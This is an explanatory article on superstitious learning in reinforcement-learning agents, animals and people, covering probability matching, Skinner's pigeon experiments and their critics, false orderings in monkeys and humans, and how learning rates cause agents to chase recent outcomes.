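# Superstitious learning by reinforcement-learning agents in random environments

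## What counts as superstition in a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a reward from the environment, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. The agent is usually a computer program, but the description also fits a pigeon or a person. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. A policy can be as simple as "always press the left button", but more often it is a set of probabilities, such as left 60% of the time and right 40%, which the agent changes as it learns.

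Learning from rewards works as long as the rewards carry information about actions, but sometimes they carry none. An action and a reward can coincide by chance, and an agent that adjusts its policy after every reward will also adjust it after these coincidences. Superstitious learning is a lasting change in an agent's choices, values or predictions caused by chance pairings of actions or patterns with outcomes.

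This use of the word comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he fed hungry birds at regular intervals whatever they did, and reported that most of them developed a ritual, such as turning in circles, "as if there were a causal relation" between the ritual and the food. The birds' behaviour may have a different explanation, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) argue in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, but *Superstition in the Network* (2019) still applies the term to deep-learning agents that play video games.

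### Two kinds of random environment

The simplest place to look for superstition is a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, but this machine has several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown odds. An outcome's base rate is its fixed long-run frequency, so an arm with a 40% base rate of winning pays out on roughly 400 of 1,000 pulls.

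Outcomes are independent when the machine draws each one afresh with the same odds. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) say a sequence has order L if each outcome depends on the L outcomes before it. A light that alternates between left and right has order 1, because its last position determines the next. Independent outcomes have order 0, so past results are useful only for estimating the base rate.

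With action-independent reward, the agent has the same chance q of a reward whatever it does. A policy that picks action a with probability π(a) earns, on average, the sum of π(a) × q over all the actions, which equals q because the probabilities add up to 1. Pressing one button forever therefore earns the same average reward as alternating or choosing at random. Behaviour analysts call this arrangement a response-independent schedule. A bandit with equal arms, where every option has the same expected reward, is equivalent when each pull either wins or loses.

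Psychologists who study causal judgment use a measure called Δp, which *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* defines as the probability of the outcome when the supposed cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. When reward doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the true Δp is zero, but the agent can only estimate it from a sample. Suppose each trial has a 40% chance of reward whatever the agent does, and the agent has pressed a lever on five trials and left it alone on five. The two counts of rewards will be equal in only about a quarter of such samples. In the rest, the lever looks helpful or harmful, and a learning rule that acts on the difference begins to learn a false relationship between pressing the lever and reward.

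When outcomes are independent but biased, however, the agent has something true to learn. In the standard prediction task, a ball appears on each trial on the left of a screen with probability 0.7 or on the right with probability 0.3, and the agent earns a reward if it guessed the side correctly. Guessing "left" earns a reward more often than guessing "right", so the best policy is always to guess left. Once the agent knows which side is more common, the order of past outcomes is useless to it.

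### The arithmetic of the 70/30 task

Suppose the agent guesses left with probability x, regardless of what has happened before. It is right with probability 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. This increases with x, so the agent does best at x = 1, guessing left every time. This policy is called maximising, and it is right 70% of the time.

Probability matching means choosing each option as often as it pays off, so here x = 0.7. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, calculate the chance of a correct choice at the same odds as 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the majority outcome has probability p, matching is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is (1 − p)(2p − 1) less than maximising. At 70/30 this shortfall is 12 percentage points, close to the maximum of 12.5 points at 75/25.

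An agent that keeps no running total and guesses whichever side came up last is correct whenever two successive outcomes agree. Both are left with probability 0.49 and both are right with probability 0.09, so its accuracy is again 58%. Copying the previous outcome does as well as tossing a 70/30 coin because that outcome is itself a 70/30 draw and has no bearing on the next one. Feher da Silva and colleagues make this point about "win-stay, lose-shift", the rule of repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss. With only two sides, a loss means the ball was on the other side, so this rule makes the same guesses as copying the last outcome.

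A matching agent and one that chases the latest result therefore have the same accuracy, and both guess left 70% of the time. A researcher can tell them apart by comparing how often each guesses left just after a left ball with how often it does so just after a right one.

| Policy | Guesses left, overall | After a left ball | After a right ball | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left (maximising) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
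| Toss of a 70/30 coin (matching) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Copy the last outcome | 70% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| Majority of the last three outcomes | 78.4% | 91% | 49% | 61.4% |

The majority-of-three rule is a milder case of the same problem. An observer who looked only at totals would call it over-matching, Saldana and colleagues' term for choosing the better option more often than it is rewarded, but not always. Yet how often the rule picks the better option still changes by 42 percentage points depending on the last ball.

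Subtracting the fourth column from the third gives a usable measure with the same form as Δp, where the previous outcome replaces the cause and the agent's guess replaces the effect. It is zero for the maximiser and the coin-tosser, and 100 points for the copier. It is negative for an agent that commits the gambler's fallacy, expecting a right ball because a left one has just appeared. If such an agent always guesses the opposite of the last outcome, it is right only 42% of the time.

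### Three signs of superstition

Fixation occurs when a policy settles on one option although no option is better. It can occur when reward does not depend on the action or when the arms are equal. In the 70/30 task, however, settling on left is optimal. Always pressing the same button can therefore be superstitious or optimal depending on the environment, and an observer cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

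Fixation usually develops through a feedback loop, which Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe in summarising Skinner's account. An accidental pairing with reward makes a response more frequent, which creates more chances for another accidental pairing. If luck is the cause, identical agents that start afresh should settle on different options, so a built-in preference is the better guess when they all settle on the same one.

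A separate sign is the dependence of choices on recent outcomes, which the subtraction above measures. Some dependence is reasonable, especially early on. An agent that has seen four balls should let the fifth influence it, because it can learn the base rate only from outcomes. But if it keeps a plain average, the thousandth outcome can move its estimate by at most a thousandth, so by then its guesses should hardly react. Dependence that persists after hundreds of trials points to recency, which means giving recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones. This discards useful evidence when the odds are fixed and the draws are independent.

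The remaining sign is an inflated value estimate. Many agents keep a running estimate of each option's expected reward, and luck can push that estimate above the true value. If an agent tries two arms five times each, and each arm gives a reward half the time, the higher of the two observed reward rates will average about 62%. An agent that picks the arm with the higher rate is choosing partly on luck, but it treats that luck as evidence that the arm is better.

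The direction of the error depends on how one picks the arm. If the arm is chosen in advance, a bandit algorithm's average for it tends to be too low, because the algorithm abandons arms after a bad run and doesn't collect the samples that would correct the average. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can be positive when the analyst or the agent uses the results both to choose the arm and to decide when to stop. Only this upward error counts as a sign of superstition here.

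These signs can appear separately. An agent that copies the last outcome never fixates. A fixated agent may have no value estimates to inflate, since some training methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent that matches by tossing a private coin has a poor policy, which loses 12 points of accuracy, but it isn't superstitious because it shows none of the signs. Feher da Silva and colleagues stress that "matching" describes average behaviour and not the strategy behind it, so in practice the label is little help in deciding whether an agent is superstitious.

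### When a superstition costs something

In the 70/30 task, an agent that copies the last ball is correct 12 percentage points less often than one that always chooses left, and an agent that has settled on "right" is correct only 30% of the time. Under action-independent reward, every policy earns q, so fixating on one action doesn't reduce reward, and seeking more reward won't dislodge the fixation. Any harm from it has to come from something outside that definition.

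Rituals use up animals' energy and make them miss other opportunities, as Mills (2011) explains in *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, an article about the biologists Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt's bandit model. If each performance of a ritual reduces net reward by c, an agent that performs it with probability x receives q − cx on average, and the best policy is to drop it. Reward net of effort is then no longer independent of the agent's actions. Abbott and Sherratt found superstition more likely when the ritual's drawbacks are small relative to its perceived benefit, and when the individual's prior beliefs favour it.

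Small penalties are also hard to detect. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives half the time and the ritual reduces the net reward by 0.01 per trial. An agent that sees only the net total needs about 5,000 trials with the ritual and 5,000 without it just to shrink the typical chance error in the comparison to 0.01.

Spending effort on a useless ritual may still be a reasonable bet. *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (Foster and Kokko, 2008) models when natural selection favours treating one event as the cause of another. A mouse that dives underground at every rustle wastes effort when the sound is only wind, but it cannot tell the wind from a cat, and failing to hide from a cat is far worse than hiding needlessly.

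Some rewards don't account for effort at all. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning to use tools such as web search, they often reward only a correct final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a needless search then carries no penalty, since the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly. Their case resembles superstition but doesn't qualify, because the link between cue and tool didn't arise by chance: they planted a misleading cue in the training questions. To discourage needless calls, they deducted 0.5 from the reward for each one that a second model judged unnecessary.

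The odds can also change. An agent that has come to choose the other arm once in 1,000 trials will wait 1,000 trials, on average, before trying it again. If that arm has meanwhile become the better one, the agent's habit, harmless before, now loses it reward. *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* cites the psychologist Gallistel's suggestion that probability matching is useful in changing environments because it keeps every option under test. Saldana and colleagues add that fixed odds are rare in real life. Probability matching may therefore suit the environments where animals and people actually learn, even if it looks foolish in a 70/30 task.

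Finally, people may draw false conclusions from the agent's data. Researchers sometimes let a bandit algorithm assign the participants in an experiment, so that more of them get whichever treatment seems to be working. Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, warn that such an algorithm can send many participants to one of two equally good treatments. If the other treatment had unlucky early results, it gets too few further trials for its average to recover, and the two appear to differ. In their simulations, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate as high as 13%.

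Collecting more data does not help much. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) prove that for UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, the bias in a tied arm's average, measured in standard errors, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T) over T trials. Increasing the number of trials from a thousand to a million therefore removes less than a third of the bias. They also find that statistical tests are most distorted when the arm under test is tied for best, which is when an agent's preference for one of the tied arms reflects no real difference between them.

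## Do animals and people form superstitions when reward is random?

Skinner's pigeons are the best-known case of superstitious learning and also the most disputed. He kept each bird at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it for a few minutes a day in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper within reach every 15 seconds, for five seconds at a time. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the last made brushing movements towards the floor.

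In Skinner's account of accidental reinforcement, a ritual grew stronger when food happened to follow it and weakened when the bird repeated it without being fed, a process called extinction. A ritual could therefore develop only if the next feeding came soon enough. An interval of 15 seconds between feedings worked very well and one of a minute much less well, although a bird that already had a ritual would keep it up at longer intervals.

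Skinner's most detailed record comes from a single bird that hopped from its right foot to its left while food arrived once a minute. When he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 more times before it almost stopped. The hop came back when he resumed the food. After he stopped the food again and the hopping died out, the same schedule produced a different ritual, walking about the cage, and the hop never returned. This switch would be expected if chance selects the response, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that the hopping record is the only quantitative evidence in Skinner's paper.

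### Luck or the anticipation of food?

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with systematic measurements. Four of their pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds, while an observer recorded 16 kinds of behaviour. Just after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one activity until the food came. All four birds eventually pecked at the wall that held the feeder.

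Skinner's account does not easily explain how this pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so food followed that behaviour more often than any other. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. In one bird this happened between the seventh and eighth sessions, with no earlier pecking for food to reward. Because pigeons eat by pecking, Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the time since the last feeding had come to trigger the response that food itself triggers, much as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate.

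The birds had also learned something about when food would arrive, which depended on the time since the last feeding and not on their actions. On the irregular schedule, food never arrived 13 to 21 seconds after the previous feeding, and two birds pecked less during roughly that window. Feeding by the clock is therefore random only with respect to what the bird does.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, used Skinner's 15-second interval and got a different result again. Within the first two daily sessions, all of their first four birds were circling away from the hopper after eating, then returning to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. None of them pecked the wall.

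Such uniformity is hard to reconcile with Skinner's own reasoning. He expected a hundred photographs taken two seconds after feeding to look much alike, but a hundred taken after ten seconds to show birds all over the cage doing different things. Chance should therefore have given the birds different rituals. Timberlake and Lucas also recognised most of Skinner's rituals as parts of the common pattern they saw, so the variety he described may partly reflect which part he noticed in each bird.

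They then tried to change the behaviour. Training two birds to peck and two to turn in circles beforehand had little lasting effect. Birds also still approached the hopper wall when being near it in the last three seconds before food was due cancelled the delivery. But when the food came from the middle of the floor in a large chamber, the birds circled it, much as pigeons search the ground for seed. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out the species' normal food-seeking behaviour. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that ring-necked doves behave much like pigeons on these schedules, whereas chickens scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging.

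Skinner remained "quite sure" of his observation, according to an excerpt from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. Among his critics, Staddon and Simmelhag accept that rituals other than pecking can last a long time, and Timberlake and Lucas admit that their own explanation may be difficult to prove. But the later evidence that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review is mostly against him. Many pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food almost stopped pecking when food came regardless of what they did, although by Skinner's account chance pairings of pecks and food should have kept them pecking. The pigeons' rituals are therefore poor evidence of superstitious learning, since most of them probably come more from how pigeons look for food than from chance.

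A choice between two levers is a cleaner test because it easily shows whether a reward changes the next choice. Morgan (1974), in *Effects of random reinforcement sequences*, gave rats two levers and arranged the rewards so that the last one did not predict which lever would produce the next. At first the rats tended to return to the lever that had just produced a reward, especially when they pressed again quickly. This tendency weakened as the random rewards continued. Several rewards in a row on one lever made the rats only slightly more likely to choose it, and only early in training. Morgan thought that rats naturally repeat a rewarded choice, but do not necessarily keep doing so when repetition brings no extra reward.

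### False order in monkeys and people

Some superstitions persist, and they can be more elaborate than a preference for one lever. In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022) showed three rhesus monkeys pairs of pictures on a touchscreen and rewarded them with water. Each session used ten new pictures. Five had a hidden ranking, and touching the higher-ranked picture of a pair always earned water. The other five had no ranking, and water came at random. Pairs from the two sets were mixed together and unmarked. The monkeys trained on only four pairs from each set before being tested on all ten pairs from each set, so a monkey that had formed a ranking could apply it to pairs it had never seen.

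Each monkey completed 20 sessions under each of two reward schedules for the unranked pictures. Under the neutral schedule, touching any of these pictures was rewarded at the monkey's recent success rate with the ranked pictures, about 75%. The discouraging schedule lowered the chance of reward for pictures the monkey chose often. If the monkey had passed over a picture n times since last touching it, touching it again was rewarded with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ⁺¹. The chance of reward was therefore 30% for a picture touched the last time it appeared, 51% for one passed over once, and 66% for one passed over twice. The best policy under this schedule was to touch all five pictures equally often.

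Under both schedules, all three monkeys nevertheless chose among the unranked pictures as though the pictures had an order. This order was weaker under the schedule that discouraged it, but two of the three monkeys still carried it over from training to the new pairs. With the unranked pictures, the monkeys were as likely to repeat a choice after a loss as after a win.

That indifference to reward rules out simple accidental reinforcement, but it also means the preferences may not have come from reward at all. The monkeys may have just liked some pictures more than others. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations don't predict which order a monkey will adopt, and that predicting this would require an account of the monkey's intrinsic preferences. Comparing how different monkeys ranked the same pictures would have helped test for such preferences, but each monkey saw different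 sets.

Another explanation they offer is that the monkeys generalised from the ranked pictures. All three had experience with ordered sets, ranging from a month to years, and may have assumed that every set had an order. If so, the superstition was their assumption that there was something to learn, and the random rewards only failed to correct it.

Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Neuron Encoding of Learnability in the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from neurons in a frontal region of the monkeys' brains that responds to the outcomes of decisions. These neurons carried some information about whether a trial came from a learnable or an unlearnable set before the monkey saw the outcome. This signal was stronger in monkeys that were less prone to see order where there was none.

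People doing the same task gave up a false order more readily when the reward schedule discouraged it. In Jin, Jensen and colleagues' *Learning of predictable rules mixed with random reinforcement in humans* (2024), 40% of participants failed to learn even the real ranking and scored 52%, close to guessing. Most of those who learned it also ranked the pictures that had no real ranking under the neutral schedule. Under the discouraging schedule, only about 35% of the learners did so, and less strongly.

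The participants then arranged the pictures in the order they believed was correct. After the neutral schedule, their arrangements matched their earlier choices, and people with stronger false rankings were more confident in them. After the discouraging schedule, the arrangements no longer matched. Following a false ranking doesn't reduce reward when reward is independent of action, so participants had no reason to abandon theirs until the schedule rewarded them less for following it.

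*Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement* reports a more persistent effect in a later experiment that used only a discouraging schedule. One group of people saw combinations of geometric shapes and another saw natural images. Both groups developed significant orderings, and the effect was marginally stronger with the shapes. If people were just choosing the pictures they found attractive, one might have expected the natural images to produce the stronger effect. A group can show a significant average ordering even if many of its members have none, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the 35% figure.

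### When people feel in control

In psychology, an illusion of control is an expectation of personal success that is higher than the real odds justify. It is a belief, whereas the rituals and rankings above are behaviour, and one can occur without the other.

In an experiment by Ono that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe, 20 students sat at three levers while points arrived regardless of what they did. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, measured behaviour and belief in ten people who worked alone for three sessions. Participants could click a coloured rectangle, and when it was a certain colour, points arrived at irregular times whether they clicked or not. From the first session to the last, the median clicking rate fell by about a third, and the median rating of their control over the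 points fell from 5 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three people still gave ratings of 5 or more at the end.

Another 28 people, arranged in chains, first watched someone else do the task. Each chain began with an actor who clicked only when the rectangle had the colour that came with points. When that colour stayed the same from one participant to the next, nearly everyone copied the actor's pattern, and they rated their control higher than people who did the task alone did in their first session. A superstition that tends to fade in one person can therefore persist when other people copy it.

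Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, let people try many more possible rituals. Their 281 participants had 100 trials in which to find rewarding sequences of keypresses, using any combination of four keys. Rewards came regardless of the sequence, on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. About half of the participants also predicted each reward and rated their control every ten trials. The rest gave ratings only at the end.

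People tended to use win-stay, lose-shift. In the four groups with reward rates up to 70%, they were at least 15 percentage points more likely to repeat a sequence after a win than after a loss. They tried a narrower range of sequences as the reward rate rose. For a similar keypress task, *The formation of superstitions in an uncontrollable environment* also found that people with high reward rates converged on a few patterns.

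Some of this convergence can occur without any belief about which sequences work. Over 100 trials, an agent that repeats a sequence until it fails and then moves to a new one will try about 90 sequences at a 10% reward rate but only about 11 at 90%. This rule cannot explain all of the convergence, because at 90% people had settled on familiar sequences and mostly kept to them even after a failure. The difference between their behaviour after wins and losses shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points.

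People's sense of control rose with the reward rate up to about 50%, then levelled off. It tracked the reward rate they perceived more closely than the actual rate. They tended to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. Lu and colleagues also found that higher reward predictions preceded higher ratings of control, and those ratings preceded higher predictions, so the two may reinforce each other.

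Participants in the keypress game had to submit a sequence on every trial, so they could compare sequences but never saw what happened when they did nothing. In Benvenuti and colleagues' task, people could stop clicking and watch the points keep arriving, which may be why so many of them lost the illusion.

### Credit for a feature that cannot matter

Except under the discouraging schedules, the random rewards in these tasks carried no information about which action to choose. A learner can also make the same mistake while learning a real link between actions and rewards. In outcome-irrelevant learning, the learner credits a reward to a feature of the action that cannot have affected the reward, such as which hand pressed the button.

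Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2021), in *Assigning the right credit to the wrong action*, measured this in 514 people without a psychiatric diagnosis, aged 14 to 24 at recruitment. On each trial, participants chose between two abstract images, which led with different odds to one of two further pairs. They then chose from that pair and won either one play pound or nothing. The odds depended on the images, but the computer placed each image on the left or right at random, and participants pressed the matching key to choose it. The instructions and practice trials made clear that only the images mattered.

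People were still about 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to press the same key again after a win than after a failure to win. This held even when the next trial led to a different second pair, so the effect could not reflect what they had learned about the images in the previous one. When the same pair returned, a win increased people's tendency to choose the winning image again by 12 to 16 percentage points more if that image was on the same side than if it had switched sides. Wrongly crediting the key can therefore lead people away from the better image. Earlier work by the same researchers found that the effect persisted after more than 500 trials.

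People who reported more compulsive washing, checking and grooming showed more of this learning. The association remained after Shahar and colleagues controlled for anxiety, depression, unusual beliefs and the ability to plan through the task's two stages. It fits the idea that compulsions develop from misplaced credit, but a correlation in healthy volunteers cannot show which came first or whether something else causes both.

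### What a reward-driven model reproduces

Jin and colleagues compared their monkeys with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a value Q for each option. After choosing an option and receiving reward r, the agent updates that option's value to Q + α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate. The agent is more likely to choose options with higher values, and the temperature, T, sets how random its choices are. Ignoring any bias towards one side of the screen, it picks picture X over picture Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(Q_X − Q_Y)/T)).

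The researchers fitted these settings to each monkey's choices and simulated 1,500 sessions per monkey under each schedule. They then measured how steeply the choices separated the unranked pictures into an order. Because this measure involves sorting the pictures first, even random choices produce a small slope.

| Reward schedule | Monkeys | Q-learning | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
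| Discouraging | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Under the neutral schedule, Q-learning produced a false order as strong as the monkeys', although less of it carried over to new pairs. To see how this can happen, suppose all values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.02 and every picture pays 75% of the time. A picture the agent has chosen 40 times will have an average value of about 0.42, and one it has chosen 20 times will have a value of about 0.25. At a temperature of 0.07, close to the fitted ones, the agent will pick the first picture more than 90% of the time. An early difference in how often it chose the two pictures has become a strong preference, much like the fixation that occurs in other algorithms.

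The discouraging schedule breaks this loop because the favourite is still rewarded only 30% of the time, which lowers its value. The simulated agents showed no order, while the monkeys did. But the fitted settings weaken the comparison. For two of the monkeys, the temperature was about 16 and 22. Even if one picture had a value of 1 and the other 0, an agent with those settings would choose the better one less than 52% of the time, so these simulated agents were bound to choose nearly at random. The fit shows that past rewards explain little of what those two monkeys chose, but it doesn't test every kind of reward-driven learner.

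Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In the experiment with shapes and natural images, neither an optimised Q-learning agent nor a random one could explain how people chose. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, had already argued that reward values alone cannot account for the way monkeys work out a genuine ranking. Reward values are therefore unlikely to account fully for how they form a false one.

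Misplaced credit is easier to reproduce. Shahar and colleagues' model gives each response key its own value, which rises after a win, as an image's value does, and influences the next choice. A model that stored values only for images could not produce this error. The fitted learning rate for the keys averaged 0.29, so a reward loses about half its influence after two further updates.

Morgan's rats reacted less and less to the lever that had just delivered a reward. An agent with a fixed learning rate would keep reacting to it, because the agent moves its estimate by the same fraction of each error on the thousandth trial as on the first.

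## When does a learning rule track recent results instead of the base rate?

The Q-learning update from the monkey simulations can home in on a base rate or chase recent results, depending on its learning rate:

Q(new) = Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward the agent received and the one it expected. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an agent with an estimate of 0.7 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves to 0.73 after a win and to 0.63 after a loss. When the true base rate is 70%, wins are frequent enough for their smaller changes to offset the larger drops after losses. The estimate is correct on average in the long run for any constant learning rate, but the learning rate determines how much it fluctuates around the base rate.

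### Falling and constant learning rates

Suppose the agent sets α to 1/n on its nth trial. Its new estimate is then ((n − 1)Q + r)/n, the equally weighted average of all outcomes so far. This estimate converges on the base rate, and if that rate is 70%, the typical error shrinks from about 0.145 after ten trials to 0.0145 after a thousand.

With a constant α, the latest outcome has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. At α = 0.3, the last five outcomes carry 83% of the weight, even if thousands came before them. Old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives, so the estimate never settles. For independent outcomes with base rate p, its long-run variance is

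α/(2 − α) × p(1 − p).

At p = 0.7 and α = 0.3, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.19. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces it only to about 0.11. Even after a million trials at that learning rate, the agent's estimate of the base rate is only as precise as a plain average of 19 outcomes.

Swings of this size matter most when two options have similar reward rates. The last column below shows the share of trials on which an agent's estimate is higher for the worse of two arms, using a normal approximation. The arms give rewards 70% and 60% of the time, and the agent sees the results of both on every trial.

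| Learning rate | Standard deviation at p = 0.7 | Equivalent plain average | Worse arm looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | about 6 outcomes | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 19 outcomes | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 199 outcomes | 2% |

Suppose an agent in the 70/30 guessing task always guesses the side with the higher estimated probability, and its estimate for left is 0.7. At α = 0.3, a single right ball lowers the estimate to 0.49, and the agent switches its guess to right on the next trial. At α = 0.1, the agent switches only after four right balls in a row.

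An agent that instead guesses left with probability Q, its current estimate of the chance of a left ball, is correct 58% of the time at any constant learning rate α. An agent that guesses left at random 70% of the time has the same accuracy. But the first agent guesses left more often after a left ball than after a right one. The difference is exactly α, so it is 30 percentage points when α = 0.3. When α = 1, the agent always repeats the last outcome.

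Many other schedules lie between 1/n and a constant. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* gives two conditions that guarantee convergence: the learning rates must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. A constant rate fails the second condition. A rate of 1/n² fails the first because it falls too fast, and the agent stops learning while its estimate still depends mostly on luck. The first outcome always keeps at least half of the total weight, so an agent's earliest results can mislead it as well as its latest ones.

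Designers often choose a constant rate anyway. *Learning to Act* explains that many reinforcement-learning agents learn partly from their own estimates of what will happen later, and these improve with training, so recent values deserve more weight. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) shows that an agent that keeps adjusting can outperform any algorithm that converges, even on a problem that never changes, and finds the same advantage in computer Go. This can happen when one estimate has to serve many situations and the agent benefits from refitting it to the current one. A bandit with fixed odds and independent draws has only one situation, so the adjustments only track random variation in the results.

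### How much forgetting a changing world requires

If the odds change, a plain average adjusts too slowly. Suppose an arm pays out 70% of the time for 1,000 trials and then 30% of the time. The plain average will take about another 1,000 trials to fall to 0.5. With a constant step size of α = 0.1, the estimate will on average be below 0.5 after seven trials.

The best learning rate depends on how fast the true value moves and how noisy each observation is. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity. The hidden mean takes a random step on each trial, with variance v, and the agent observes it with added noise of variance s. If w is the variance of the agent's current belief about the mean, the best learning rate for the next observation is

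α = (w + v)/(w + v + s).

After the observation, the agent's uncertainty falls to (1 − α)(w + v). When nothing drifts and the agent starts with no idea of the mean, these equations give learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is the plain average again. With drift, each step of the hidden mean adds uncertainty and each observation removes some. The two eventually balance, and the learning rate settles at a constant K that solves

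K² + LK − L = 0, where L = v/s.

When L, the ratio of drift variance to noise variance, is 0.01, the best constant learning rate K is about 0.095. K rises to 0.27 at L = 0.1 and 0.62 at L = 1. When the odds are fixed, L and K are both zero, so no constant learning rate above zero is right.

Solving the equation for L gives L = K²/(1 − K), so a learning rate of 0.3 is best when L is about 0.13. With a 70% chance of winning, the noise variance is 0.21, and the chance of winning would have to change by about 16 percentage points per trial for that learning rate to be best. This estimate is rough because the Kalman filter assumes bell-shaped noise and a mean that can drift without limit, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

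### Sound reasoning from a wrong assumption

Odds can also change suddenly instead of gradually. Yu and Cohen used this possibility to explain why people react to chance patterns (*Sequential effects*, 2008). In the experiment they reanalysed, people pressed a button to show whether a letter "o" was small or large. The order was random, but people responded faster when a letter continued a run of repetitions or alternations.

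Yu and Cohen compared two learners that estimate the probability that the next letter will repeat the last one. Both use Bayes' rule to update their estimates on evidence, but the first assumes that the probability is fixed, while the second assumes that on each trial it stays the same with probability c and is otherwise redrawn at random. Over a simulated session of 1,560 trials, the first learner's reactions to chance runs became much weaker in the second half, whereas the second learner, like people, showed no such decline.

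The second learner's calculations are complicated, but a simple rule comes close. If x is 1 for a repetition and 0 for an alternation, and P is the predicted probability of a repetition, then

P(new) ≈ (1 − c)/2 + (c/3)x + (2c/3)P.

This update is nearly the same as one with a constant learning rate. The influence of each past trial is multiplied by about 2c/3 with each new trial. The first term pulls the prediction towards one half, since the odds may just have been redrawn. In the human data, the influence of past trials was multiplied by 0.57 per trial. The exact Bayesian learner discounts past trials at that rate when c is about 0.77, so people behaved as though the odds changed about once every four trials.

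By this account, someone who reacts to chance runs is reasoning well from a wrong assumption. The evidence against that assumption builds up very slowly. Yu and Cohen let a learner adjust c after each prediction error and gave it a random sequence with even odds. The learner moved towards c = 0, at which the past is irrelevant and the prediction is always one half, but this took on the order of 50,000 trials. As c falls, the learner gets less information about c from the sequence. For example, odds that change every 1.15 trials produce almost the same data as odds that change every 1.16 trials.

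A learner can also forget old outcomes while believing that the odds never change. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, propose that precise beliefs take more of the brain's resources to hold. Their model learner assumes fixed odds and updates by Bayes' rule, then replaces the result with a similar but vaguer belief that takes fewer resources. Because its belief never becomes precise, new outcomes keep shifting it, and the influence of old ones fades exponentially. The model also reproduces a pattern they found in people's predictions, which leaned towards recent outcomes but away from certain earlier ones.

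The two accounts imply different remedies. Convincing people that the odds are fixed should help if they believe the odds change, but not if they cannot hold a precise estimate. Yu and Cohen mention earlier evidence that people react to chance patterns even after being told that the order is random. This evidence favours the account based on some kind of limit, unless the participants didn't believe the experimenter. The question doesn't arise for a program with a constant α, because its designer chose how quickly it forgets and it has no beliefs about change.

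### Telling noise from change

A learner that doesn't know how changeable its environment is could try to estimate this from the outcomes. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people do this. Its 18 participants chose between blue and green rectangles. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one color was correct 80% of the time, and which color this was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants had the volatile phase first.

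People gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase. A Bayesian learner that estimated the rate of change as it went along predicted their choices better than models with learning rates fitted to each person. But the evidence for this difference in weighting depends partly on the method of analysis. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) reports no significant difference between stable and volatile phases when learning rates are estimated trial by trial and then averaged, possibly because the phases differ in length.

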